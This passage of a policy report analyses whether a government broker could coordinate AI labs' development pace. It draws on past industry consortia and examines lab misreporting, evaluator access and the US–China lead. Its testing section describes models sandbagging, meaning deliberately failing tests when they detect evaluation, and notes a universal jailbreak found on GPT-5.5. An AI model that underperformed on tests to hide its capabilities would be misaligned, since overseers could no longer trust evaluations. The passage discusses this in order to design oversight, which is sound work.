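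The estimated productivity gain depends heavily on the statistical method. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Supplemental Materials*, compare companies' patent applications after adjusting for research spending. Each additional unit of participation was associated with about 1.2 percent more applications in one version and almost 10 percent more in another. In a simpler comparison, frequent participants had about 23 percent more applications than other companies with the same research spending.

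The two results can both be right, because sharing research has two opposite effects on how much a company spends on its own. A company that gets an answer from its partners doesn't need to find it again, so it can spend less. But it may need to do more research of its own to understand and use what its partners know. In Sakakibara's model of this second effect, a consortium of companies from different industries leads its members to do more research, because each has more to learn from the others.

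SEMATECH's members were all chipmakers that needed the same manufacturing equipment, so they probably duplicated a lot of each other's work. A drugmaker and an electronics company in a Japanese consortium would have had much less to duplicate. The studies also differed in scope. Irwin and Klenow looked at one consortium in one industry, while Branstetter and Sakakibara combined results from many consortia, some of which may have reduced spending.

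In this respect, American AI labs look more like SEMATECH. They build similar models, use similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so sharing their research would probably save each of them a lot of work. But this would not necessarily slow them down. SEMATECH's members could have spent less and still learned just as much, and an AI lab in a close race would be tempted to run its next experiment on the chips it had freed.

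In a later paper, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara measured patenting in the technologies that Japanese consortia targeted, before, during and after the projects. Consortia did better when members could learn a lot from each other and when they concentrated on basic research. They did slightly worse when members competed to sell the same products. AI labs may have much to learn from each other, but they also compete directly for customers. If the pattern carries over to AI, sharing basic research on new models is probably the kind of cooperation most likely to speed labs up, so a broker who wanted a slowdown should be most careful about it.

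### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and raise their standards. No law required this, though a presidential commission on the accident influenced the decision. The government was involved mainly through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and carries out its own inspections.

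INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor has always been a member. Members let teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies into their plants, and they report equipment failures and minor incidents to a shared database. In 2025, INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments.

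After an evaluation, INPO gives the company a confidential report and an overall rating, from 1 for the best plants to 4 for the worst. INPO tells all members about incidents that could happen at other plants, but keeps the details of each plant's evaluation private. It believes engineers would speak less frankly if outsiders could use its reports against them.

INPO's confidentiality has limits. Its members' mutual insurer receives the evaluation reports, and the results affect their premiums. The NRC gets some of the data and can watch evaluations if the member agrees. If INPO finds that a company has broken federal rules, it first tells the company to report the violation itself. If the company doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

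If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive, and then its board if necessary. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that suspension would make it nearly impossible to insure a plant. He also explains that the companies cared so much about each other's plants because the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, requires all of them to contribute if one plant has a serious accident, so in effect they insure each other.

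INPO has achieved this with a memorandum of agreement with the NRC and, apparently, no antitrust exemption. Its members don't exchange data on power markets, and INPO expects them not to use what they learn for competitive advantage. This is much easier when companies cooperate on running plants safely than on how much electricity to sell.

The results look good. The typical American plant now produces more than 93 percent of the electricity it could produce if it never stopped, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the industry after Three Mile Island, Rees also considers self-regulation a surprising success. But the figures come from INPO's own chapter. The NRC also imposed many new safety requirements after the accident, so INPO can't take all the credit. INPO admits that its current goal of halving serious operating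 events from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

Critics have also doubted that the NRC was always as firm as this account suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was true, pressure from other companies and the insurer may have mattered more than the NRC did, or plants may have been less safe than they appeared. In 1990, two congressmen asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine the relationship between the NRC and INPO. GAO (1991) reports that they thought INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's own work if the agency used them properly.

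Some of the conditions that helped INPO also hold for AI labs. There are only a few labs, and their leaders have already signed a common accord. Each lab also has a reason to worry about its least careful rival, because an accident at one lab could bring restrictions on all the others, just as another Three Mile Island could have closed reactors across the country.

AI labs lack a more important condition, which is that members compete little with each other. When utilities founded INPO, most of them had local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could tell one in Georgia about a faulty valve without losing customers. An AI lab that let rival engineers inspect an unreleased model would reveal its plans to competitors that could use them within weeks.

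Competitors might still be able to cooperate this way, though. INPO reports that some utilities now compete with each other and still share safety information. But they joined INPO before they were competitors, and they could lose their insurance if they left. Labs would have to start sharing while already competing. They could use government examiners instead of rival engineers, which would protect their secrets but give up the peer expertise that INPO relies on.

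Nuclear plants also had a commercial reason to be careful. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so it sells more electricity. INPO never asks its members to produce less. An AI lab that delays a model for more tests sells nothing from it in the meantime. No American agency can withdraw an AI lab's licence the way the NRC can withdraw a nuclear plant's, and none has an agreed standard for a well-run lab. Congress could create some of these conditions, for example by making labs share the cost of each other's accidents. But it couldn't stop them from competing for customers without creating the cartel that antitrust critics fear.

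### Carmakers and smog

The federal government had encouraged American carmakers to work together on devices that reduce car pollution. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had cooperated to hold these devices back. The government was only partly a broker, because it didn't run the joint work or receive confidential reports from it.

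The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. According to the Justice Department, they then eliminated competition in developing and installing the devices, and used the agreement to limit what they would pay outside inventors for patents. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes an example from the suit, a part that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. All new cars had it from the 1963 models onwards, but the Justice Department claimed that the companies could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

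The other example concerned exhaust-cleaning devices. The suit alleged that car executives had falsely claimed it would be "technologically impossible" to put them on all 1966 models. According to the Justice Department, the carmakers later did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied all of this, and no court decided whether it was true. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone. In October 1969, the companies settled without admitting liability. States, counties and cities that wanted damages tried to block the settlement, but the judge refused to let them join the case. In one of the private cases that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded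 they weren't trying to prove any specific delay.

The alleged conspiracy is plausible because the companies shared inventions, so a carmaker that developed a better device gained little by being first. All of them also saved money as long as nobody had to install it. In Gan's model of the AI race, sharing findings similarly slows the dangerous technology, but in the carmakers' case it may have slowed the remedy. Labs that agreed to adopt the same safeguards at the same time could likewise end up waiting for the least willing member.

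The case also shows how cooperation between companies can deprive regulators of information. When each company speaks for itself, one may admit that a device is feasible because it hopes to sell the device or embarrass a rival. If all of them claim it is impossible, officials need an outsider to prove them wrong. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement therefore banned the companies from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. It also banned them from sharing confidential information about pollution controls.

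In 1982, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California relaxed some of these terms. Its *Modified Final Judgment* let the companies do lawful joint research again and file joint statements with regulators, but they still couldn't agree to delay a device or promise each other not to file statements of their own. An AI broker could similarly let labs test models together but require each to report separately and forbid them to agree on what to report.

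### Medical supplies in the pandemic

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect competitors from antitrust liability when an official brings them together under an agreement. In March 2020, President Trump gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to arrange such agreements on COVID-19. The secretary delegated this power to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2021).

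FEMA invited companies and the public to an online meeting on May 21 in its *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020). The attorney general then made the finding on competition that Section 708 requires and announced it in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). FEMA published the finished agreement on August 17. According to MedTech Dive, it covered the manufacture and distribution of critical medical supplies, ran for five years and set up a committee chaired by FEMA.

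The agreement was only a framework, and companies could start coordinating on particular products once FEMA had activated a plan of action. In October, FEMA met the participants to discuss the first plan, which covered masks and other protective equipment (FEMA 2020). The plan followed in December, almost seven months after the first meeting.

The stated goal of FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021) is for companies to share information that helps officials get supplies to the places that need them. FEMA arranged more meetings in December and added further plans of action in 2021. None of this shows how many extra masks reached hospitals because of the agreement, and by December manufacturers had already had most of a year to expand production on their own.

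The useful part of this precedent for AI is its procedure, which shows that an official can lawfully bring competitors together, with the antitrust authorities involved, and have them plan jointly in an emergency. But seven months would be far too slow for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in days, so an AI agreement would have to exist beforehand. FEMA's agreement was meant for pandemics in general as well as for COVID-19. Officials could draw up a similar standing agreement for AI and activate a plan if a model crossed some threshold.

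The mask agreement provides little evidence about whether labs would keep their promises. Hospitals wanted more masks than manufacturers could make, so a manufacturer that shared its plans had little reason to fear losing sales. Its interest matched the government's aim, which wouldn't be true of a lab that had agreed to pause.

### Purpose, foreign rivals and enforcement

The table compares the conditions under which the companies cooperated.

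| Case | Members' own interest | Foreign rival | Who could punish a member | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | Better chips | United States | MITI, by withholding subsidies | Against the rival |
| SEMATECH | Cheaper research | Japan | Nobody; members could leave | Against the rival |
| INPO | Fewer accidents and breakdowns | None | The NRC, the insurer and other members | Towards safety |
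| Carmakers | Postponing a cost | None of importance | Nobody until the 1969 suit | Towards delay, allegedly |
| Medical supplies | More sales | None | Nobody | Towards more supply |

In all five cases, the members cooperated in ways that served their own interests. Four of the stated purposes also served those interests, so their success isn't surprising. The exception was the carmakers, whose joint work was supposed to produce cleaner cars but who saved money by waiting. A broker would therefore have to ask what each lab gains by obeying and by cheating, rather than rely on a well-written statement of purpose.

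If the allegations in the smog case were true, the carmakers kept a slowdown going for years without any enforcement. None of them had much to gain by breaking ranks, because few customers would have paid extra for a car that polluted less. Customers do pay for better AI models, so labs would need supervision to delay a new model together, though they might delay an expensive safeguard without it.

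Both consortia that strengthened a national industry aimed to do so from the beginning and included only domestic companies. Neither started as a safety project. None of the five cases shows cooperation on safety turning into a national competitor, which is the outcome critics of a broker fear.

This is only mildly reassuring, because nuclear operators and carmakers had no important foreign rival to turn against. Their technical cooperation even extended abroad. By the late 1960s, Toyota, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz were giving papers to the American carmakers' technical panels. INPO runs a regional centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators whose members include two Chinese state-owned companies, although American export controls have recently reduced what it can share. AI labs would be cooperating while their government openly competed with China, as SEMATECH's members cooperated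 during competition with Japan.

Enforcement probably explains part of the difference between INPO and the carmakers. Both industries shared technical information that the public couldn't see. But INPO had an insurer that could charge careless members more, and it had to make sure the regulator heard about violations. The carmakers had nothing comparable. The two industries' interests also differed, so the comparison can't show that a similar watchdog would have made the carmakers install the devices sooner.

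Five cases are too few to separate these influences, and they aren't a random sample. They are well known partly because they succeeded, failed spectacularly or have unusually good records, while many ordinary failures have left no trace. Only SEMATECH's effect on its members' research has a direct statistical estimate, and that estimate is uncertain. INPO reports its own success, and the case against the carmakers never went to trial.

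These cases can support using a broker for shared testing and incident reports, where INPO is a fairly close precedent. They also give a good reason to keep chips and capability research out of any safety arrangement. They offer almost no evidence on whether competing labs would obey a limit on how fast they develop AI, because none of the governments asked rivals to slow work on the product they were competing to sell.

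## Whether the reports can be made truthful and kept confidential

Nuclear plant operators report their own mistakes to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which keeps the details private. AI labs would find this much harder, because officials who read their reports could hold back their products and a leak would help their competitors.

### Why a lab might misreport

Whether a lab understates or overstates its capabilities would depend on how officials use its reports. If a pace limit applies only to the leader, the leader has a reason to understate. For example, if the rule holds back any lab more than three months ahead, a lab with a four-month lead needs to hide only one month of it to avoid the limit. If contracts or political favour go to the strongest lab, every lab has a reason to overstate.

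Labs will tend to disclose late if a disclosure can bring restrictions on a product. In July 2026, Axios linked the export controls on Anthropic to a dispute over the seriousness of a weakness in the company's safeguards. Suppose a lab finds a similar flaw just before a launch. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that officials would respond to a report by holding the product for four weeks, at a cost of $50 million a week. Prompt reporting would then cost the lab $100 million on average. If officials would catch a late report only one time in five, they would need a fine of more than $500 million to make waiting unprofitable. They could also lower the cost of prompt reporting, for example by promising shorter holds to labs that report their own flaws.

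A lab may want the Pentagon to think it is strong and the broker to think it is weak. This conflict helps the broker, which can compare the lab's reports with what the lab tells customers and investors. A company selling shares can't safely tell the broker it is far behind while telling investors it is far ahead.

Reports can also mislead without anyone lying. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. Outsiders learned of this difference only because METR had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe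 from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, but a company will be tempted to round a figure so close to a limit in the convenient direction.

Some figures are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. By the autumn, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, but a broker that received only the employees'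 estimate would have a very misleading idea of how fast the models were improving.

### Computing records

Reports of computing use are the hardest to fake, because cloud providers, chip sellers and power companies keep their own records. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would occupy about 100,000 chips for a month if each could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of its capacity. A lab would struggle to hide that, but it could more easily disguise what the chips were doing, since the same machines can train a model, run experiments or serve customers. Officials would need the lab's own software logs to tell these uses apart.

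The records also show how much computing power a lab used, but not how much progress it made with it. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. A broker that watched only computing power would have seen it grow at its usual rate while progress roughly doubled. For the same reason, a cap on computing power becomes looser over time. If a lab learns to train the same model with half the operations, an unchanged cap lets it train a much better one.

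### Repeat testing

A broker can also test the models itself, as CAISI already does. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, so tests are much better at catching exaggeration than concealment. If a lab claims that its model can break into a network without help, officials can ask for a demonstration. If the lab claims that its model can't, a failed test proves little, because a different prompt, better tools or more attempts might have succeeded.

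A lab that wanted to look weak could submit an early version of its model or train the model to fail tests. The model might also underperform on its own when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some outside testers were able to read models' reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging that isn't evident from their answers. Examiners would also have to know which models exist. Much of the acceleration METR described came from unreleased models that Anthropic had been using internally, and a test before release would catch such models late or never.

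Even a cooperative lab may change a model after examiners have tested it. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

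Tests also become less useful for comparing labs as models approach the top score. wunan, a poster on the forum LessWrong, relays a claim that Anthropic's models had nearly reached the top score on all of the company's own tests of AI research ability. If one lab scores 98 percent on such a test and another scores 99, the gap between them could be a week or a year. A broker would have to keep commissioning harder tests and keep the questions secret so that labs couldn't train on them.

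### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no test would find, such as a hidden model or a false date in a report. They can't measure a model's capabilities any better than the lab can, and they may misunderstand work they only partly see.

A lab that filed a false report would usually need many people to stay silent. If 200 employees know the report is false and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling the broker, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one tells falls to 18 percent.

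OpenAI fired three safety employees in October 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders.

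California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't list private evaluators as recipients of protected reports, and a lab that breaks a voluntary pacing agreement hasn't necessarily violated the act. A law that set up a broker could fix both problems by naming the broker as a recipient and protecting staff who disclose that their lab filed false reports about its pace.

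### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. He proposed giving them continuing, employee-like access so that they could check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made a weaker commitment when they signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't require employee-like access. They have until December 31 to hire one.

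Anthropic was the first lab to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Since October, six METR staff have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

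OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced narrower agreements with four organisations. The table shows what both labs have arranged.

| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
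| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays for the work; early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; can't publish results on internal-only models |
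| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team but isn't on an approved list. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

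A bigger problem for a pacing agreement is what OpenAI has asked the evaluators to examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator who studies one training run may learn a great deal about that model's behaviour without learning when the lab started its next run.

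METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what evaluators could contribute. Before the embedded programme began, four METR researchers had started an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They read internal data, interviewed staff and reached a rough estimate that no outsider could have produced. But METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

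If McCandlish is right, publishing everything would make the race worse, which is a good reason to send the full evidence to a broker instead. Neither lab has arranged to do so. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank supervisors, but bank supervisors report to the government in confidence, the law entitles them to see a bank's records, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators' access to labs still depends on company policy.

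Evaluators' contracts could stop them from telling a broker what they find. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts forbid testers to disclose confidential information without approval unless a law or court requires it. If embedded evaluators work under similar terms, they can report a violation to officials only once Congress requires such reports.

Evaluators' financial ties to labs and small staffs are further weaknesses. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a lab should assess it. Jacob Krell of the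 security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). That is probably true of a full audit, but checking that a lab waited 60 days before using a new model would take much less work.

Checks can deter labs without catching every lie. In the earlier example of tempted labs, a broker that catches a quarter of the labs that race needs a penalty of at least 4. With four independent checks that each catch a quarter, it catches 68 percent and needs a penalty of only about 1.5. Real checks are less independent, because tests, software logs and evaluators all depend partly on what the lab hands over.

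### How a request can reveal the ranking

A broker can keep every report confidential and still reveal some of what is in them by acting on them. Suppose it asks a lab to wait if, and only if, the lab is at least three months ahead of its nearest rival. One lab thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from six months behind to six months ahead. If the broker asks it to wait, the lab learns that it leads by three to six months. If the broker doesn't ask, the lab's expected position falls from level with its rival to 1.5 months behind.

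When the broker tells the leader that the wait is over, the leader also learns that another lab has nearly caught up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams give up the most safety when the race is close and they know each other's strength.

Common rules avoid most of this. The broker could announce in advance that any lab whose model passes a certain test must wait 60 days before building on it. A lab that passes learns only that it has reached that level, which it could have found out for itself. As long as the broker doesn't disclose who has passed, the lab doesn't learn whether its rivals reached that level last month or are still a year away.

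Under such rules, a lab in fourth place must wait as long as the leader did, although its model adds much less danger, and the broker can't ask the leader to use more of its lead for safety work. Labs may also stop just short of the threshold, or hide that they have crossed it, and the broker would be relying on tests that quickly become outdated. Replacing a test can also hint at a lab's progress. If officials suddenly add a harder test of biological skills, every lab will suspect that a rival has passed the old one.

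The wording of a rule can also reveal confidential information. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to a model that advances the frontier. A lab may not know whether its new model does, and if it has to ask the broker, it will learn whether it leads. A law could avoid this by setting a fixed score as the threshold or by comparing each model with the same lab's previous one.

A broker that still wanted to treat the leader differently could disguise its requests by sending them to other labs too. In the example above, the lab has a one-in-four chance of being at least three months ahead. If the broker also asks a third of the labs that aren't that far ahead to wait, a lab that receives a request can be only 50 percent sure that it is that far ahead, instead of certain. But many labs would then lose time for no safety benefit, and a biased official could favour a lab and claim the choice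 was random. Asking every lab the same questions on the same dates would take less of the labs' time. It would also prevent a simpler leak, in which a lab learns that another is using an unusual training method because the broker asks about it.

### Public records, job moves and spies

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most of the labs' reports would qualify. The exemption doesn't by itself keep the reports from Congress or the courts, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* might try to obtain them. Congress could write stronger protection into the law creating the broker,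 but complete secrecy would also prevent the public from noticing if officials favoured one lab. California's annual anonymised account of incidents is a reasonable compromise, although there are too few labs for them to be fully anonymous.

Confidentiality is harder to protect with staff than with documents. An official who has read every lab's reports would be valuable to any lab as a recruit, and labs pay far more than the government. Federal ethics law restricts how former officials may lobby their old agencies, but it generally doesn't stop them from joining a company they once oversaw. Hiring officials from labs is also a problem, because they may favour their former employer or plan to return to it.

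Banning officials from joining a lab for six months to a year after they leave the broker would help, because much of what they know would be out of date by then. Long-term research plans would stay valuable for longer. But the ban would also make fewer experts take the job, and the government already struggles to hire them. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

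The broker would also give foreign spies one place to look for every lab's secrets. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including files from security-clearance investigations. American officials suspected China. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese spies are already inside every frontier lab. If so, the broker's files might add little to what the spies know about any one lab, but would save them the work of comparing the labs.

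The best way to protect confidential reports is to collect less information. A broker that enforces a waiting period needs dates and records of use, not the model or the methods that produced it. Evaluators could read the sensitive material on the lab's premises and send the broker only their conclusions. This would make it harder for officials to recheck old evidence or compare labs in detail, but anyone who stole the reports would get dates and test results rather than instructions for building a better model.

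### Who should hold the reports

A security agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) has the most experience guarding secrets from foreign states. It can classify the reports, and its staff understand cyberattacks. But it also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so labs might exaggerate to win its business, and officials who want to race could use the reports to choose which capabilities to acquire. The NSA has also sometimes failed to keep its own secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of its documents in 2013, and a group known as the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016.

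CAISI, a civilian standards body, already tests the labs' models and has fewer reasons to want a dangerous capability for itself. But it has a small budget, can't punish anyone, and belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers most export controls. A lab that reports a weakness to CAISI may worry that officials elsewhere in the department will use it to restrict the lab's products. Congress could forbid that except in an emergency, but labs would have to trust officials not to invoke the exception too readily.

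An independent third party could promise labs that neither the military nor the export-control office would see routine reports. The Freedom of Information Act generally doesn't apply to private organisations, but courts can still order them to hand over documents. A third party that labs choose and can dismiss would have little power over them. One that advised labs on pace without a government mandate might also face the same antitrust claims as the software company in the Atlantic City case.

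Several organisations could share the work. Third-party evaluators could read the raw material inside the labs, under a law that guarantees their access and requires them to report violations. A civilian agency could choose and pay the evaluators, receive their conclusions and enforce the rules, while a security agency protected the civilian agency's computers without routine access to the files. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission divide their work in a similar way. Each handover would add delay and another chance of a leak, and if the evaluators missed something, the agency would have no evidence of its own to catch it. But no single organisation would have both a complete picture of the labs and a strong reason to misuse it.

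## How rival states would respond to a coordinated slowdown

An American broker could slow down OpenAI or Google, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba, so Chinese labs might close the gap during a slowdown. The Chinese government might also change its own plans, depending on whether it saw the American labs' cooperation as mobilization or as restraint that it could match.

### How far behind Chinese labs are

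In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to work out how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It estimates that Chinese labs trail American ones by six to seven months, and that they would trail by 13 to 14 months without fast-following, which means using what the leader has already shown, released or leaked to advance at lower cost.

The first figure relies mainly on the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model was at that level. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

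Most estimates of the gap from 2026 are slightly lower. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the foreign-policy think tank CFR, said that an American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months.

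Epoch AI measures the American lead using model release dates, which probably understates it. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead to account for this, although the headline figures appear to leave them out.

### What fast-following is worth

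ChinaTalk's second figure is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

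80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese labs four times as many chips. The comparison follows from the institute's figures, in which a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or a fourfold increase.

There is some direct evidence that distillation works. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Chinese labs also copy on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months.

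ChinaTalk estimates that fast-following is worth slightly more than 6.5 months because it includes more than distillation. A lab that trails by a few months can also buy the same training data much more cheaply, read about techniques others have proved, or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk doubts the argument that Chinese labs keep up by using their chips more efficiently, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more of the efficiency gains themselves. It also says the evidence behind the distillation estimate is scarce, so the 13-month figure could easily be wrong by several months.

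### How long the lead would last

Suppose American labs are 6.5 months ahead of Chinese labs and both are progressing at the same speed. If American labs halve their speed and Chinese labs don't, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 13 months.

A slowdown by American labs could also slow Chinese labs. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between a leader and a follower. The usual estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking estimate measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ if the follower depends on copying, because a slower leader gives it less to copy.

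Copying can bring a lab close to the leader, but not past it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave this as a reason for banning his AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. To overtake American labs, Chinese labs would have to make up the whole 13 months through their own work.

If copying always closes half of the distance between the American frontier and where Chinese labs would be without copying, the actual lead is the other half. The full distance starts at 13 months. If American labs go at half speed, it shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 26 months. After one year it is seven months, so the actual lead is 3.5 months. In the simpler calculation, the lead would be only half a month by then.

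| American speed | Lead lasts, if Chinese labs lose nothing | Lead lasts, with fast-following |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of today's | 26 months | 52 months |
| Half | 13 months | 26 months |
| A quarter | 9 months | 17 months |
| Stopped | 6.5 months | 13 months |

The last row agrees with the AI Futures Project, which puts the US lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This only weakly confirms the result, because both depend on similar assumptions about copying.

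Epoch AI's method could hide a shrinking American lead. After a year at half speed, American labs would be ahead by the amount of progress they now make in 3.5 months. But that progress would have taken them seven months, so the measured gap would be seven months, slightly more than at the start. Officials who relied on it would think the slowdown had not reduced the lead.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

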